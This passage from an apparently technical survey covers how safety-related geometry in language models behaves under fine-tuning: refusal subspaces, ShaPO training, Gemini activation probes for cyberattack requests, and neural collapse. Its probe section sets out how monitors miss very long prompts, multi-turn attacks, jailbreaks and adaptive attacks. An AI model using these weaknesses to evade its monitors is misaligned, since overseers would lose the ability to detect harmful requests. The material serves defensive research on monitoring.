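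RefusalGuard's penalty applies to the average edit on the training data, so it doesn't limit how far any particular activation moves. A stricter method could remove the component in the refusal subspace from every edit, replacing δ with δ − B₀B₀ᵀδ. At the first edited layer, this would leave B₀ᵀh unchanged for any input. It still would not guarantee refusal, because later layers also depend on the rest of the activation.

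### The dispute over safety subspaces

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether there is any separate safety geometry to preserve. In each of five small Llama and Qwen models, they found the directions in which alignment training changed the weights most. If these directions were specific to safety, a developer could use them to filter later updates.

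One study fine-tuned aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful replies, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the leading alignment directions. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the leading quarter of the directions retained 43 per cent of the gain in mathematics and 46 per cent of the rise in harmfulness. The same number of randomly chosen directions retained about 20 per cent of each. The leading directions thus contributed more than random ones to both changes, so they were not specific to safety.

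The pattern is less even in Llama-2 7B, where the leading quarter retained 36 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 per cent for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were about 40 and 30 per cent. This suggests some selectivity, although the mathematics scores are rounded too coarsely for a precise comparison.

Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on data that was 20 per cent harmful and removed the alignment directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random directions did, and it generally hurt mathematics performance more.

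They also compared the subspaces that contain most of the activations' squared length for 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "not linearly separable", but overlapping subspaces do not establish this. Suppose two harmless messages have activations (1, 5) and (2, 5), and two harmful ones have (5, 1) and (5, 2). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the two subspaces overlap completely, yet the line z₁ = z₂ separates the harmless messages from the harmful ones. The result therefore does not rule out accurate linear monitors.

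The two papers agree that fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safety, and that directions which control refusal in one version of a model may not control it in the next. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works within a fixed model, and the drift of 0.31 fits their view that such directions are not stable.

Ponkshe and colleagues expect protecting a subspace to reduce usefulness about as much as it improves safety, whereas Asif and Amiri obtained a large gain in safety with a small loss of usefulness. One likely reason is that the methods differ. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered weight updates after training, using directions chosen for their size. Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard restricts activations during training, in directions chosen for their effect on refusal. This can work even if those directions also serve other purposes, as long as the model can learn the new task mostly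 without them.

Asif and Amiri don't report a run that protects a random subspace of the same size, so part of the benefit may come from restricting the edits, regardless of which subspace is protected.

### Geometry control during alignment training

A developer can also try to make safety less fragile before anyone fine-tunes the model. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ShaPO. ShaPO controls the geometry of the training loss as a function of the weights, so it does not hold any region of latent space in place.

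ShaPO trains a linear probe to distinguish safe from unsafe replies and selects the 1 per cent of neurons whose output vectors align best with the probe. At regular intervals during training, it finds the small change to these neurons' weights that raises the loss most, then updates the model to lower the loss with that change applied. This favours weights around which the loss is flat, so that small changes to the selected neurons raise the loss only slightly.

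When Yang and colleagues added this step to a standard alignment method, the average attack success rate on four unfamiliar safety benchmarks fell from 22.8 to 20.2 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The rate was 21.0 per cent when they applied the step to all weights and 22.7 per cent when they applied it to random neurons. Adding a training objective designed for noisy data and a separate reward model, without the step, reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent. Including the step as well reduced it to 0.7 per cent, their best result.

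Yang and colleagues estimate how far the weights can move before the loss exceeds a limit τ:

distance ≈ √(2(τ − L) / λ),

where L is the current loss and λ the largest curvature in the selected directions. ShaPO lowered λ from 15.0 to 6.2 compared with the standard method, which would lengthen this distance by about 55 per cent if τ − L stayed the same. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and fine-tuning can make large ones or alter other weights. The experiments covered new prompts and mislabelled training data, not later fine-tuning.

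### Activation monitors on new kinds of input

A monitor can fail on new inputs even when the model has not changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), and the results informed the monitors Google has since deployed.

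The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed. The last column gives false alarms on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where stated, the probes' training data included no very long prompts.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Very long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
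| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe caught most short attacks but almost none of the very long ones. It averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt has little effect on the average. If 1,000 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,000 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

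Using the highest token scores solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger one 59 per cent of the time. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

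The selected probe missed 26 per cent of conversations that become harmful over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Sending only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash alone and produced fewer errors overall, but the uncertainty ranges for the errors overlap.

The evidence on changes of topic is limited. Kramár and colleagues set the alarm threshold using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, and the selected probe then raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of harmless coding prompts. All the attacks concerned cybersecurity. The main test sets did not vary the language, so a low error rate on them is no evidence that the probe would recognise the same request in another language.

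### Neural collapse

Certificates would be easiest to obtain if each class occupied a tiny, well-separated region. Training can produce almost exactly this arrangement. Late in training, the last-layer activations of each class shrink towards a single point, which Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered in 2020 and called *neural collapse*. If the classes are equally large, these points form the corners of a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle for three classes. According to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026), the simplex requires the number of classes to be at most one more than the number of dimensions.

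The angle between the directions from the simplex's centre to any two of its C corners has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), which makes it about 96 degrees for ten classes. The network assigns each activation to the nearest corner, so the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their corners. If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre, each is about 0.75 from the nearest boundary, the largest margin that ten equally spaced classes can have at that distance.

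Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether this arrangement protects a network. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 until collapse occurred, then let an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, which reduced accuracy to zero. The altered images' activations moved from the correct corner to near another, usually at only a small angle from its direction, rather than scattering across latent space. When the researchers chose the target class in advance, the attack succeeded every time. Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the simplex.

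In the clearest case of well-separated representations without robustness, the margin in latent space was as large as it could be, but the margin in input space was tiny because the encoder stretched small input changes into large latent ones.

Collapse is not necessary for robustness either. When Su and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples, both the ordinary and the altered training images collapsed to the same simplex, but TRADES, another training method that produces robust networks, did not lead to a simplex. Standard networks also failed to collapse fully on test images, so the simplex geometry holds mainly for training data.

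In the standard networks, early layers resisted the attack better than the last one. A rule that assigned each image to the nearest class average in an early layer still labelled about 40 per cent of the altered images correctly. The attack targeted the network's final output, so this does not show how accurate the rule would be if it were attacked directly.

Later work has not restored the link between collapse and robustness. *CÆNL* (2026) cites these results as a reason to test robustness separately from how compact the classes are. Other researchers try to change the geometry. *3D-ANC* (2025) combines evenly spaced classes with further training to protect classifiers of three-dimensional shapes. *CCAR* (2026) replaces the simplex with an arrangement that gives each class its own block of dimensions. Collapse may also be rarer in practice than in theory. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness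 of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it within a standard number of training steps on four image and text datasets.

### Deliberate pressure

Activation monitors for language models have a similar weakness, because attackers can optimise inputs to land in the region a monitor treats as safe. Kramár and colleagues say that their improved probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Such attacks also remained a problem for the steering methods in earlier sections. Retraining a monitor on known attacks may help against similar ones, but it gives no guarantee against attacks found by a new search.

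### Keeping a certificate valid

The most direct response to an update is to certify the model again. This is quick for a convex hull and a flat final layer, but randomised smoothing needs far more computation. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every fine-tuning by default. Duan also found that information available before deployment predicts which monitors will degrade, so a developer can check those first.

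The default repair Duan proposes is to realign the monitor without new labels. In principle, a developer could run the same texts through both versions of the model, fit a map between their activations and adjust the monitor's weights as in the help-desk example. This can restore accuracy but not a proof, because a fitted map is only approximate.

Freezing every layer below the certified region gives a stronger result. If nothing that feeds into the region changes, the encoder remains the same function, and certificates about it stay valid for all inputs. However, only later layers can then learn the new task, and they may also learn to respond differently to the same activations. Ponkshe and colleagues cite one study in which freezing only the parts most closely tied to safety preserved refusal and two in which it was not enough. Freezing the weights also fails if something else alters the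 activations, as in the run without RefusalGuard's penalty, where attack success rose to 41 per cent.

Training can also preserve the geometry while the model adapts. RefusalGuard tests this approach most directly, and its method lowered accuracy by about 2 points on harmless tasks and by more after harmful fine-tuning. ShaPO requires an extra pass through the model at each step where it searches for the worst change. Both methods lowered failure rates in experiments, but neither limits how far an individual activation can move, so a certificate would still need checking after training.

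Monitoring for drift takes less work than certifying again, but it requires a fixed set of harmful prompts and re-estimating the refusal directions after each update. In Asif and Amiri's experiments, a cone drift of 0.07 accompanied a rise in attack success from 7 per cent to 10 or 11 per cent, so an alarm set above that level of drift would have missed the loss of safety. They used drift to explain failures and did not test it as an alarm.
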